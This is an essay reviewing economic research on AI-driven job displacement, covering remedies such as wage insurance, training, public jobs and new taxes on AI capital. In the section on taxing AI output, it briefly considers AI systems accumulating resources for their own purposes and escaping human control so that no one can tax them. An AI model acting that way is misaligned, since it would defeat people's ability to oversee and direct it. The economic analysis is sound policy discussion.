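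One could say that democracy worked even though voting became polarized, since voters who had suffered replaced their representatives. But voters can get a political response without being compensated for their losses. *Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2025) found that the American tariffs that followed, in 2018 and 2019, had no significant effect on employment or earnings.

AI might not have the same political effects as the China shock, which hit particular towns. The workers AI has affected so far are mostly young people looking for office jobs, and they live all over the country. They may have more influence than furniture workers did, or they may find it harder to organize because no single district has enough of them.

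The more dramatic historical comparisons are weaker evidence. Dorrell notes in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that German unemployment was just over 30% in 1933, the year Hitler took power, and that trust in political institutions fell in Portugal, Greece and Spain as unemployment rose in the early 2010s. But American unemployment was about 25% in 1933, and the United States elected Roosevelt and built a welfare state, while Portugal, Greece and Spain are still democracies.

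Growth could calm these conflicts. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, expects AI to raise social tension but thinks higher output and the ability of democratic governments to respond may offset it. People in rich countries are also far better off than workers were in the early industrial revolution, so losing a job is less likely to mean hunger. But the American economy grew for most of the years Autor and colleagues studied without calming the exposed towns. Growth probably calms conflict mainly when a government uses the gains to help the people who lose out.

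### What could limit concentrated power?

Competition law is the usual way to limit powerful companies. Carvalho argues that for several decades regulators have asked mainly whether a merger would hurt consumers, for instance by raising prices. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, had a broader purpose. Senator John Sherman compared a man who controlled the sale of necessities to a king. Carvalho wants regulators to return to limiting economic control, because an AI company could cut prices every year and still become dangerous.

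This would require new measurements. Regulators often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the market shares in one industry. An industry split equally among four firms scores 4 × 25², or 2,500. The score would be the same if one of those firms also held 25% of both the chip and electricity markets, because the index doesn't measure power across industries.

Carvalho suggests tracing chains of ownership instead. Suppose an investor buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51% of ten companies worth $1 billion each. The investor controls all 111 companies but is entitled to about 30% of their combined profits (51% at the top, 26% in the middle and 13% at the bottom).

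Competition law has worked slowly in the past. The merger wave that Kurz describes began five years after the Sherman Act passed, and the government didn't break up Standard Oil until 1911. Carvalho expects AI companies to spend heavily on lobbying and lawyers, and says citizens may have to rely on rivalry within the elite to make any progress. Even strict enforcement would only spread power among more owners, so it wouldn't restore the leverage of people who own nothing if they had already lost it.

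Other proposals deal with the state. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring by law that humans oversee critical decisions and that people can understand laws without help from AI. They would also track how far courts, lawmakers and security forces rely on AI. Given their account of why states behave well, the most valuable rule would probably keep people in jobs where refusing can stop an abuse, such as making arrests or using force. But a country that keeps human soldiers might fall behind one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues accept that limits like these are mostly stopgaps without international agreement, and they say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for preventing gradual disempowerment.

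Carvalho also proposes *sortition*, which means choosing some legislators and minor officials by lot, as ancient Athens did and as many countries still do for juries. Legislators chosen this way would owe nothing to donors and would resemble the population they serve. They would also know less than elected legislators, and voters could not remove them for doing badly. Carvalho thinks AI could reduce the lack of knowledge by supplying expertise. That may be true, but inexperienced legislators who rely on AI for advice would give influence to the AI's makers, which is one of the outcomes the reform should prevent.

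Drago and Laine would rather deliberately build technologies that keep people needed. Trammell and Patel call any permanent version of this hopeless because, as long as wages keep rising, replacing workers becomes more profitable and somebody will eventually do it. Both could be right over different periods. Delaying full replacement by twenty years would give people twenty more years to use labor's leverage before losing it.

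### Would reform come in time?

Ordinary people won the institutions that protect them through a long struggle in which workers could stop production and elites feared revolution. In *AI and the Transition Paradox*, Sterri argues that the more workers AI replaces, the more people need new institutions and the less power they have to win them. Sterri is answering the psychologist Steven Pinker, who observes that countries spend more on education, health care and social insurance as they get richer. If Pinker is right that this happens more or less automatically, there is no paradox. But the countries in Pinker's statistics all needed their workers while they were getting rich, so we can't infer from them what would happen in a country that got rich without needing its workers.

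Voters may not ask for help early either. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, which Carvalho cites, 62% of people expected AI to have a major effect on workers over the next twenty years, but only 28% expected a major effect on themselves. AI has improved a lot since then, so people may be more worried now. But people who expect AI to hurt only others have little reason to campaign for a new tax or benefit. Those who lose out might blame immigrants or foreign countries instead, as Sterri fears.

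The paradox is weaker if automation is partial, because the workers who do the remaining essential tasks become scarcer and better paid, and their strikes do more damage. American dockworkers went on strike in 2024 and won protection against fully automated equipment, though not the total ban on automation they had asked for, as Dorrell recounts. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in scripts in 2023, after a strike of nearly five months. Both groups used their leverage, while they had it, to protect their own jobs. Well-paid electricians whom nobody can replace might have little interest in striking for displaced accountants.

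## What happens to people who lose their jobs, and what helps them?

Accountants whom software has already replaced can no longer strike, and they depend on whatever help the public has agreed to give. Economists know a fair amount about people in this position, because factories have closed and machines have replaced workers many times before. Economies have usually recovered from these shocks, but many of the people who lost their jobs have not.

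### What earlier shocks did to people

The best-known estimate of how much people's earnings fall after they lose a job comes from *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993). It used Pennsylvania state records to follow people who had worked for one employer for at least six years, and compared those who left during mass layoffs in the early 1980s with similar workers who kept their jobs. The job losers' earnings started slipping before the layoff, fell sharply when it came, and settled about 25% below what they would otherwise have been.

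Those were long-serving workers in a state whose steel industry was collapsing, so most people who lose a job do better than they did. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used national data and found that men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs lost earnings worth 1.4 years of their old pay if unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. If AI displaced many people at once, each of them would probably lose more.

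Some also die earlier. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched long-serving Pennsylvania workers to death records. Men's death rates in the year after a layoff were 50 to 100% higher than expected, and still 10 to 15% higher twenty years later. If that gap lasted, a man who lost his job at 40 would die a year to a year and a half earlier. Sick people are more likely to lose their jobs, which could explain part of the gap, but this is less of a problem in mass layoffs, when firms let go of healthy and sick people alike.

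The closest precedent for AI is probably the automation of telephone switchboards. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the American network and replaced the operators, most of them young women. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross compared cities that made the switch at different times. Most of the operators' jobs disappeared, yet young women who came of age afterwards were as likely to work as those before them, because offices and restaurants hired more of them. But a decade later, women who had been operators at the time of the switch were more likely than comparable women to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working.

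The China trade shock followed the same pattern on a much larger scale. In *Places versus People* (2025), David Autor, David Dorn and three co-authors tracked American workers and towns from 2000 to 2019. After 2010, total employment in the towns most exposed to Chinese imports more than recovered. But the new jobs, in health care, education, shops and restaurants, went mainly to young adults and to immigrants taking their first American jobs. Few former factory workers took these jobs, and people in exposed towns became less likely to move away. A town's total employment could therefore recover while the people hurt by the shock still lived there on lower earnings.

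So far, the losses from AI seem to fall mainly on people starting out, who may be better placed to recover. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadians who graduated into a recession initially earned about 9% less, and that the gap closed within ten years. But they caught up by moving to better employers as the economy improved, and law graduates can't do that if firms stop training lawyers.

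If the losses spread to experienced workers, some would probably adapt more easily than others. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre (2026) scored 356 occupations on things that help people through a job loss, including savings, age, transferable skills and the number of employers nearby. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million work in occupations that score above the median. Another 6.1 million, about 4% of the workforce studied, work in occupations with high exposure and little capacity to adapt. They are mainly clerical and administrative workers, and most are women.

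That is encouraging for lawyers and programmers, but perhaps less than it seems, because transferable skills help only if employers are still hiring for the jobs that use them, and AI may well affect similar occupations at the same time.

### Unemployment benefits

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a lost wage while someone looks for work. Longer benefits would give people time to change occupation, and larger ones would help professionals whose pay is far above the maximum benefit. But benefits also reduce the urgency of finding a job. Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that people search harder and accept lower pay as their benefits run out. One possible answer is to make longer benefits depend on training or other steps toward new work. In *Government Won’t Help the AI Job Transition*, Solon and Gramm warn that bigger safety nets could idle millions of workers. That worry is strongest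 when jobs are plentiful, but a shortage of jobs is what would prompt an expansion, and Dynan and colleagues cite research that benefits should be more generous when jobs are scarce.

The more serious problem is that many jobless people can't claim unemployment insurance. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explains that eligibility depends on past wages. A 23-year-old looking for her first job doesn't qualify, even after sixty unsuccessful applications, because she has no earnings record and no employer laid her off. Coverage was low long before AI. In the mid-2000s, only about 40% of jobless Americans received benefits, according to Brookings' *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring*. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* would set a national minimum benefit, widen eligibility and lengthen benefits automatically when layoffs rise.

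Americans who lose a job often lose their health insurance with it. A column in the Miami Herald suggests enrolling people in Medicaid when they apply for unemployment benefits, on the grounds that working-age adults are cheap to cover.

To address workers' loss of bargaining power, *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that labor unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, which would bring workers across the country into contact with unions. Sweden, Denmark and Finland have long had union-linked unemployment funds, and union membership there is far higher than in the United States. It is much less certain that such funds would rebuild American unions from their present low point.

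### Wage insurance

Unemployment benefits stop when a person takes a new job, even if it pays much less. Wage insurance starts at that point. The United States had a version until 2022 as part of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a program for people who lost jobs because of international trade. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could receive half the difference in pay for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000 in total. People whose new job paid more than $50,000 were not eligible.

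Marketplace's *The case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption* (2024) uses the example of a 52-year-old assembly-line worker in rural Tennessee. Suppose she earned $44,000 and can start at once in a job that pays $34,000. Wage insurance would pay her half of the $10,000 difference for two years, bringing her income to $39,000 a year. In the third year, her income would drop to $34,000.

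Now suppose she could find a $40,000 job by searching for another six months. The table shows her total income over four years, ignoring unemployment benefits.

| Choice | Without wage insurance | With wage insurance | Yearly pay afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the $34,000 job now | $136,000 | $146,000 | $34,000 |
| Wait six months for the $40,000 job | $140,000 | $144,000 | $40,000 |

She would be better off waiting for the better job if she had no insurance, but the insurance makes the worse job the better choice over four years, even though it leaves her $6,000 a year poorer after that. This is the standard objection to wage insurance. The usual reply is that the better job may never turn up, and that employers grow warier of applicants the longer they have been out of work.

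Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, tested which effect is stronger, using Census records for 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. People who lost their jobs just before turning 50 qualified only for TAA's training and longer unemployment benefits, while those just over 50 could also choose wage insurance. The two groups should otherwise be nearly identical, except that disability insurance also gets easier to claim at 50, which draws some people out of work. To remove that effect, the researchers subtracted the jump at age 50 among workers whose firms had applied for TAA and been turned down.

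Workers eligible for the insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. The difference disappeared after four years, but by then they had earned over $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments. Workers just too young to qualify earned an average of $68,630 over those four years, so the gain was about a quarter. The gain came mostly from getting back to work sooner. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that people settled for worse jobs, and the program more than paid for itself through extra taxes and lower unemployment benefits.

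This is unusually good evidence for a labor market program, but it covers a narrow group. A 30-year-old might lose more than a 50-year-old by settling for a job early, because they have more working years in which to benefit from a better one. The insurance also didn't make workers any more likely to switch industries, which many people displaced by AI would have to do. In France, Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) found that helping some young jobseekers partly came at the expense of others competing for the same vacancies. If wage insurance has the same effect, a national program would achieve less than the wage insurance study implies.

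Eligibility rules also limit how many people such a program helps. Canada tested a more generous version, which paid 75% of lost pay, but participants had to find full-time work within 26 weeks and few did. Germany's scheme required people to apply before starting the new job, and hardly anyone used it. The American income limit would also have excluded many of the office workers whose jobs AI threatens, such as an accountant whose pay fell from $90,000 to $60,000.

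### Litan's transition insurance

Robert Litan, an economist at the Brookings Institution, has argued for some form of wage insurance since the 1980s. In a short paper, *Wage insurance* (2015), he called it a potentially bipartisan way to help the middle class. In autumn 2026 he published a costed plan, *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, which he presents as a new strategy for protecting workers from AI-driven disruption.

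Insurance of this kind looks affordable on a rough estimate, which is not Litan's. Suppose a million people a year take jobs that pay $15,000 a year less, and insurance covers half the gap for two years. Two million people would then be receiving $7,500 a year at any time, which would cost $15 billion a year, or about 0.05% of GDP. Split among 160 million workers, the premium would be about $94 a year. If three million people a year took an average pay cut of $25,000, the cost would rise to $75 billion, which is still under 0.3% of GDP, and the premium to about $470.

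These sums are small next to the 9% of GDP that Korinek and colleagues estimated for restoring the total pay of cognitive occupations in their extreme scenario. But wage insurance is cheap largely because it covers only half the loss, stops after two years, and pays nothing to people who find no new job or whose pay falls in the job they keep. It looks affordable in a mild or moderate disruption. It would still be affordable in a severe one, but most of the harm would go uncompensated.

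Dynan and colleagues list several ways to pay for wage insurance: a premium on everyone with a job, a general tax rise, or a tax rise for high earners only. They see an advantage in the premium. Wage insurance pays some people more than others on the same wage because they used to earn more, and this seems less unfair if everyone has paid for the same protection. However, a premium on wages brings in less money as wages shrink.

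### Training

Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) write that American retraining programs have a "mixed record". The exception is sector-focused training, in which an organization screens applicants, teaches them skills for an industry that is hiring locally, and helps with problems such as transport or child care. In randomized trials, these programs produced substantial, lasting earnings gains, mostly because participants moved into better-paid industries.

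The screening means the people admitted were probably readier to benefit than the average displaced worker. A more awkward problem is that AI is now good at much of the work that some of them trained for. Per Scholas, which had one of the strongest results, trained people in New York for information technology jobs such as technical support, which were sensible jobs to train for in the early 2010s.

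Training for displaced workers can raise earnings even when it isn't so selective. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) compared similar workers who did or didn't get Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) partly because of which government investigator handled their application. Workers whose applications were approved earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. Hyman attributes this to technology changing which skills were in demand. If AI changes them faster, the gains will run out sooner, which favors short courses that people can repeat.

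Relative to GDP, the United States spends less than a fifth as much on training and job services as the average advanced economy. Private money won't fill the gap. In Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*, former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo describes the $500 million fund she launched in 2026 to help workers through the AI transition. Divided among the 6.1 million workers whom Manning and Aguirre consider most vulnerable, it would come to about $82 each.

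### Public jobs

When there are too few jobs, training and wage insurance mostly change who gets the jobs. The government can instead hire people itself. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposal in Congress to tax the units of text that AI models process. If AI causes mass unemployment, the money would fund jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Representative Greg Casar writes in The American Prospect that he wants the program to create jobs as fast as AI eliminates them.

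Hiring 1% of the American labor force, about 1.7 million people, at $60,000 each including overheads would cost around $100 billion a year, or 0.3% of GDP, before counting the value of the houses and care they would provide. That is more per person than any benefit, but people seem to want work for reasons beyond money. In a survey of 12,000 Americans cited by Dynan and colleagues, 67% thought a future without traditional jobs would be mostly bad, and 39% preferred guaranteed public jobs, compared with 31% who preferred a universal cash payment. In an experiment with Rohingya refugees, paid work improved wellbeing more than the same amount of cash alone, and two thirds of those employed were willing to keep working for a while without pay.

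From 2020, the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl offered a paid job to every resident who had been out of work for a year. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner evaluated the scheme and found that participants had higher incomes and better wellbeing, and that long-term unemployment in the town nearly disappeared. But the scheme was small, with several dozen participants in a town of a few thousand people.

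Large public jobs programs have had trouble creating new jobs instead of paying for existing ones. In the late 1970s a federal program paid for about 750,000 public jobs, and some cities used the money for staff they would have hired anyway. It is also hard to match displaced workers to the jobs available. A bookkeeper may not be able to build houses, and parents will reasonably want child care workers who chose the job. Casar's target would also require an official count of the jobs AI has eliminated, and no such count exists.

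### Shorter weeks and earlier retirement

Another approach is to share the remaining work. In Germany's *Kurzarbeit* (short-time work), a struggling firm cuts all its workers' hours instead of laying some of them off, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* notes that this helped Germany avoid a rise in unemployment during the 2008 financial crisis.

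That worked because the customers came back. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that Italy's short-time work scheme saved jobs in the short run but, when a firm's trouble was lasting, kept workers in unproductive firms and slowed their move to better ones. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that up to 90% of automation-related job losses happen in the first year of a recession. Short-time work in the next recession would therefore protect both jobs that will return and jobs that firms were about to automate, and officials would struggle to tell them apart.

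Little evidence supports a compulsory shorter working week as a way to create jobs. If workers keep their weekly pay, cutting the week from 40 to 32 hours raises the hourly cost of labour by 25%, which makes machines more attractive to employers. If hourly pay stays the same, workers lose 20% of their weekly pay. Jennifer Hunt (1999) found that when German unions won shorter hours in the 1980s and 1990s, hourly wages rose to compensate and employment did not increase. A richer society might still choose to work less, as Keynes expected.

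Earlier retirement suits people who are unlikely to find another job. A study that Dynan and colleagues cite found that long-term unemployed Germans become much more satisfied with life when they retire, while people who retire from a job report no change. The researchers attribute the improvement to losing the stigma of unemployment, because society expects 65-year-olds not to work. But early retirement is expensive, since a worker who retires at 60 instead of 65 stops paying payroll taxes five years early and needs five more years of income. It is also doubtful that young people get the vacated jobs. Jonathan Gruber and David Wise compared twelve rich countries and found no sign that keeping older people in work reduced employment among the young.

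### Should workers have to prove that AI cost them the job?

Some proposals reserve help for people displaced by AI. In *Resilient by Design*, the economist Ioana Marinescu proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" with longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. She adds a small universal payment that could grow if jobs became scarce everywhere. Third Way also ties its federal wage insurance to AI disruption. Restricting aid saves money, and a tax on AI companies is easier to defend if it pays for harm caused by AI. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* argues that these workers have a distinct problem, because they can't wait for an industry to recover if AI has made it obsolete.

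Aid that depends on why people lost their jobs can miss many of those it is meant to help. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962 for people who lost out from trade, but it never reached many of them, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). In the mid-2000s, when Chinese imports were rising fast, it helped fewer than 75,000 new workers a year, and applicants found it slow and expensive to prove that they qualified.

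It would be harder to prove that AI caused a job loss than that imports did, because customs agencies record imports. Suppose one accounting firm uses AI to halve its prices, and a rival that has never bought any AI loses its clients and closes. The rival's staff lost their jobs because of AI, but their employer's records would not show it. Employers could also abuse a rule that depends on the cause of a layoff, by blaming AI for ordinary layoffs if that got their staff better benefits, or by denying its role if they had to pay.

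Dynan and colleagues suggest a compromise, in which workers qualify through signs of structural change such as a mass layoff, a shrinking occupation or a large drop in pay at the next job. That would be much easier to administer, and the accountants in the example would qualify. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* would drop the test altogether, calling for stronger support after losing a job "for any reason". The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* also argues against elaborate new schemes. The case for a broad rule is strong. A worker whose plant closed because of imports needs the same help as one whose office closed because of AI, and some of the money saved by excluding the first would be spent on lawyers and investigators.

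### Can AI be steered toward helping workers?

All of these remedies begin after people lose their jobs. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson would rather influence what companies build. In *Building Pro-Worker AI*, they favor AI that increases the need for human expertise over tools that displace workers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *MIT Professors Argue for ‘Pro Worker-AI’ Plan In New Paper* (2026). A program that helps an electrician diagnose unfamiliar equipment would qualify, because the electrician can take on harder jobs and still has to do the wiring.

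There is good evidence that incentives affect what people invent. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that countries whose workforces aged faster, leaving fewer middle-aged people for factory work, developed and adopted more robots. If a shortage of workers can push inventors toward robots, then subsidies, research funding and public purchasing might push them away from automation.

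It may be hard to tell in advance which AI tools will help workers. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents who received an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced improved most because the AI had learned from the best agents' conversations. The assistant seems to help workers, but it also made the best agents' skill less scarce, and a system that can suggest good replies is close to one that can send them without an agent.

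Automating one person's expertise can also create opportunities for others, as Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb point out in *Do we want less automation?* (2023). Satellite navigation automated the expertise of London's taxi drivers, who had spent years memorizing the streets, and allowed many more people to drive for a living. A policy against automation would have protected the taxi drivers at the expense of these new drivers.

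Language models make the sorting even harder, because the same model can assist a worker or replace one, and the customer, not the developer, decides which. The ADP data suggest that the difference matters for young people's jobs. Trammell and Patel's objection to keeping people needed also applies here, because any subsidy would have to keep growing as wages rose.

Steering AI is most promising where the government is the main customer. A public hospital system can ask for AI that lets nurses do work now reserved for doctors, and can refuse to buy anything else. No buyer has that much control over bookkeeping software, because thousands of small firms choose their own, and most of them would be glad to spend less on bookkeeping done by hand.

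## What could governments tax if wages shrink?

Public jobs, wage insurance and better unemployment benefits all cost money, and governments now get much of their money by taxing pay. If pay shrinks, they will have to raise more from something else. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centers, chips, data, AI companies and layoffs, along with changes to ordinary taxes. It is hard to find a tax that raises a lot from people who can afford it without stopping much useful work or investment.

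Suppose a gardener would do a job for $80 and a customer would pay up to $100. A 30% tax on the gardener's pay leaves at most $70, so the job doesn't happen. The government collects nothing, and the gardener and customer lose the $20 they would have gained between them. Such losses grow roughly with the square of the tax rate, so doubling the rate about quadruples them.

Some taxes discourage almost no economic activity. A bare plot of land that rents for $10,000 a year will still be there if the government takes $6,000 of the rent, because the land exists whether or not it earns anything. But investors who need a return of 6% a year to build a data center won't build it if a tax leaves them 4%. Economists call that 6% the *normal return*. If the same data center earned 15%, the nine points above the normal return would be economic rent, and the government could take most of them without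 stopping investors from building it. Many disputes about taxing AI are really about how much of the income is rent.

### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out which taxes would do the least damage as AI takes over work. They start with the limits of taxing pay. In their model, the most a wage tax can raise, as a share of GDP, is

L / (1 + εL)

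where L is the labor share and ε measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5 and the labor share is 60%, the maximum is 46% of GDP. At a labor share of 29%, it is about 25%, which is what all American taxes together raise today, and reaching it would take a tax of 87% on wages. The practical limit would come much sooner.

Korinek and Lockwood would therefore rely mainly on consumption taxes while AI is displacing workers. Under a 25% sales tax, a person with $100 buys $80 of goods and pays $20 in tax. This has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth, so owners of capital pay too. The tax on existing wealth does little harm, because people can't go back and save less.

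A tax on capital income does more damage because it penalizes waiting to spend. If someone saves $100 for thirty years at 5%, it grows to $432. A 40% tax on each year's return reduces that to $243, which is 44% less for the saver to spend. The same tax takes nothing from someone who spends the $100 at once, whereas the sales tax takes 20% from both. In the model, a government can replace a capital income tax with a consumption tax and make nobody worse off. But the proof assumes that everyone can borrow freely and that earnings don't vary over a lifetime, so it is a weaker guide to real households.

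Consumption taxes take a larger share of income from poorer households, which spend more of what they receive, but whether those households end up worse off depends on how the government uses the revenue. A 10% tax takes $2,000 from a household that spends $20,000 and $20,000 from one that spends $200,000. If the government splits the revenue equally between them, each receives $11,000, so the poorer household gains $9,000 overall. Very rich people can still put off the tax by not spending.

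Replacing every American tax with a consumption tax would take a rate of about 37.5%. High rates would push people to buy off the books or do more for themselves. For example, a sales tax raises the price of a dishwasher but doesn't tax washing dishes by hand. Korinek and Lockwood expect problems like these, rather than taxes discouraging work, to become the main limit on taxation.

Some people who expect far less from AI recommend the same shift. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, rejects taxes designed for "outlandish" AI scenarios but favors moving toward consumption taxes. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, similarly argues in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* that taxes on income and consumption still work when AI produces the income. An advantage of a reform that makes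 sense in either case is that governments don't have to predict whether AI will displace many workers before adopting it.

### What if AI systems use the output themselves?

Consumption taxes raise little if people consume little of what the economy produces. Korinek and Lockwood describe two ways this could happen. A few owners who already have everything they want might reinvest nearly all of AI's earnings, or AI systems might accumulate resources for purposes of their own. In either case, income from chips would mostly fund more chips, and very little would be spent on consumption. The government would then have to tax the growing stock of AI capital directly, including its normal return.

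Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI capital to harvesting a forest, where cutting too much now leaves less to cut later. In their simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4% a year. Suppose AI capital is worth 100 and grows by 20% a year before tax. A 4% tax on the resulting 120 yields 4.8 in the first year, and the capital still grows by about 15%. A 20% tax yields 24, but the capital shrinks by 4% a year. Nine years later, the lower tax brings in more each year. The best rate is higher if people expect to be much richer in the future and to care less about further gains then. Korinek and Lockwood's example of this gives a rate of about 11%.

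In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), a reply to an earlier draft, the Harvard Business School economist Matthew Weinzierl objects that neither change would be very new. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax, and the American income tax exempts so much retirement saving that for most households it works like a tax on spending. Taxes on dividends, profits and capital gains are also common. Weinzierl explains these taxes by arguing that taxes serve to make an economic system legitimate as well as to raise money. If AI's owners became enormously rich, voters would have more reason to tax them, and in an economy of abundance some lost investment would matter less.

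Weinzierl sees displaced workers as the harder problem. He doubts that cash payments alone would help societies adjust and would consider paying people to do meaningful work that the market doesn't reward. Korinek and Lockwood reply that tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people don't take into account, such as social contact or political stability.

His most awkward question is why AI systems that people no longer control would let anybody tax them. This question falls outside Korinek and Lockwood's model, which assumes that the tax system still works. The harvesting idea is more useful for companies that people control but that reinvest almost everything. It could also help a government or charity that runs its own AI decide how much of the output to distribute.

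Korinek and Lockwood accept part of the criticism in their final version, writing that existing tax systems may be fairly well placed for the change and that corporate income tax could become the tax on AI capital. I think Weinzierl is right that the instruments are familiar, but he probably makes the early stage sound too easy. He expects abundance to keep consumption tax rates low, but that requires public spending to grow more slowly than the economy, which it has rarely done for long.

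### Does American tax law favor machines?

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that American taxes take between 25.5% and 33.5% of what firms pay for labor. They estimated the rate on equipment and software at about 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax cuts.

A tax gap like that can lead a firm to automate a task that a worker could do with fewer resources. Suppose a worker would do a task for $70 in take-home pay, and a machine's owner needs $90 after tax to supply a machine that does it. With a 30% tax on labor and a 5% tax on machines, the worker costs the firm $100 and the machine about $95. The firm buys the machine, even though it uses $20 more of society's resources. Automation that is only slightly cheaper than labor, as in this example, does workers the most harm.

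The low tax rate on machines comes partly from deduction rules. A company that can deduct the whole cost of a $100 machine in the first year saves $21 in corporate tax, and the government later takes 21% of what the machine earns. The government in effect buys a 21% share in the machine, so the company pays no net tax on an investment that earns only the normal return. If the company also borrows the money and deducts the interest, the government subsidizes the machine. Congress made the immediate deduction permanent in 2025.

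Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that the best mix of taxes, with lower rates on labor and higher rates on capital, would raise employment by about 4%. Korinek and Lockwood disagree about the higher rates on capital, since they would not tax its normal return. Acemoglu and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they think that investment responds only moderately to taxes and that employment is already too low for reasons other than taxes. Moving to a consumption tax would not stop taxes from discouraging work either, because a worker who pays 25% more for everything can buy less with each hour's pay.

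### Taxing profits, wealth and rents

A tax on capital income is the obvious replacement for wage taxes, because it falls on the part of national income that would be growing. Shareholders bear most of it. Workers bear some too, about a quarter of the corporate tax by the Congressional Budget Office's estimate, because the tax leads firms to invest less and leaves workers with fewer machines to work with. That effect would disappear if machines could run without workers, so the case for taxing capital gets stronger as automation advances.

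Collecting the tax is harder. Companies can move profits abroad, which a later section covers, and individuals can avoid tax on their gains by never selling their shares. Ramzanali cites figures from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a Washington think tank, that put effective federal tax rates far below the official 21%: 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit. The four companies' low rates are partly a matter of timing, since a company that deducts a data center today can't deduct it again later. But a company that keeps building more data centers can put off its tax bill indefinitely.

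A wealth tax charges owners every year on what they own, whether or not they sell. It would reach founders whose fortunes consist of shares, but it takes a larger share of low returns than of high ones. A 2% wealth tax takes half the return of someone earning 4% on savings, but a twentieth of the return of someone whose AI company grows by 40% a year. Owners can also dispute the value of private companies, which have no market price, or leave the country. Twelve OECD countries taxed net wealth in 1990, but only four did by 2017.

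In principle, a tax on rents avoids most of this, because it takes only income that investors didn't need in order to invest. Land is the standard example, since nobody can move it abroad. Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, satellite orbits, some mineral deposits and data that nobody can reproduce. Landowners bear a land tax, and it also applies to the land under a data center. But Growiec and colleagues, citing Trammell and Patel, report that natural resources earn less than 5% of income and that this share has been fairly flat. Even a tax that took all of it would replace only a fifth of American revenue. The value of land is also hard to separate from the value of the buildings on it.

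Monopoly profits could be a much larger source, but officials can easily mistake a reward for taking risks for a rent. Suppose ten companies each spend $1 billion trying to build a leading AI model. Nine fail, and one earns $12 billion. If the government treats the winner's $11 billion profit as a windfall and takes half, investors as a group get back only $6.5 billion of the $10 billion they put in, so next time they won't try. A fair tax would refund part of the losers' losses, which governments rarely do. Korinek and Lockwood find that if officials can't tell rents from normal returns at all, officials should tax both at a higher rate than they would choose for capital alone.

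### Taxing robots and compute

In 2017, Bill Gates proposed taxing robots to replace the taxes that displaced workers had paid. A robot tax falls on the firm that owns the machine and, through higher prices, on its customers. It requires a legal definition of a robot, and firms would soon design machines to fall outside it. Machines that few people would call robots also replace workers, such as a restaurant's dishwashing machine.

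In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles make a case for a temporary robot tax. In their model, the government should tax robots while some routine workers are too far into their careers to switch occupations. Once those workers retire, the best tax on robots is zero. The tax works as a way to slow automation for people who can't adapt, but not as a permanent replacement for taxes on wages.

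Compute is easier to count because a few companies make advanced chips and most of the chips sit in large data centers. Albrecht points out in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that people use "compute tax" to mean two different taxes, one on the hardware, which works like any other tax on capital, and one on each use of it. Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxing hardware while people still do most of the consuming. In a summary for Brookings, they compare such a tax to one on steel, which economists oppose because it raises the cost of everything made with steel, including cars and bridges.

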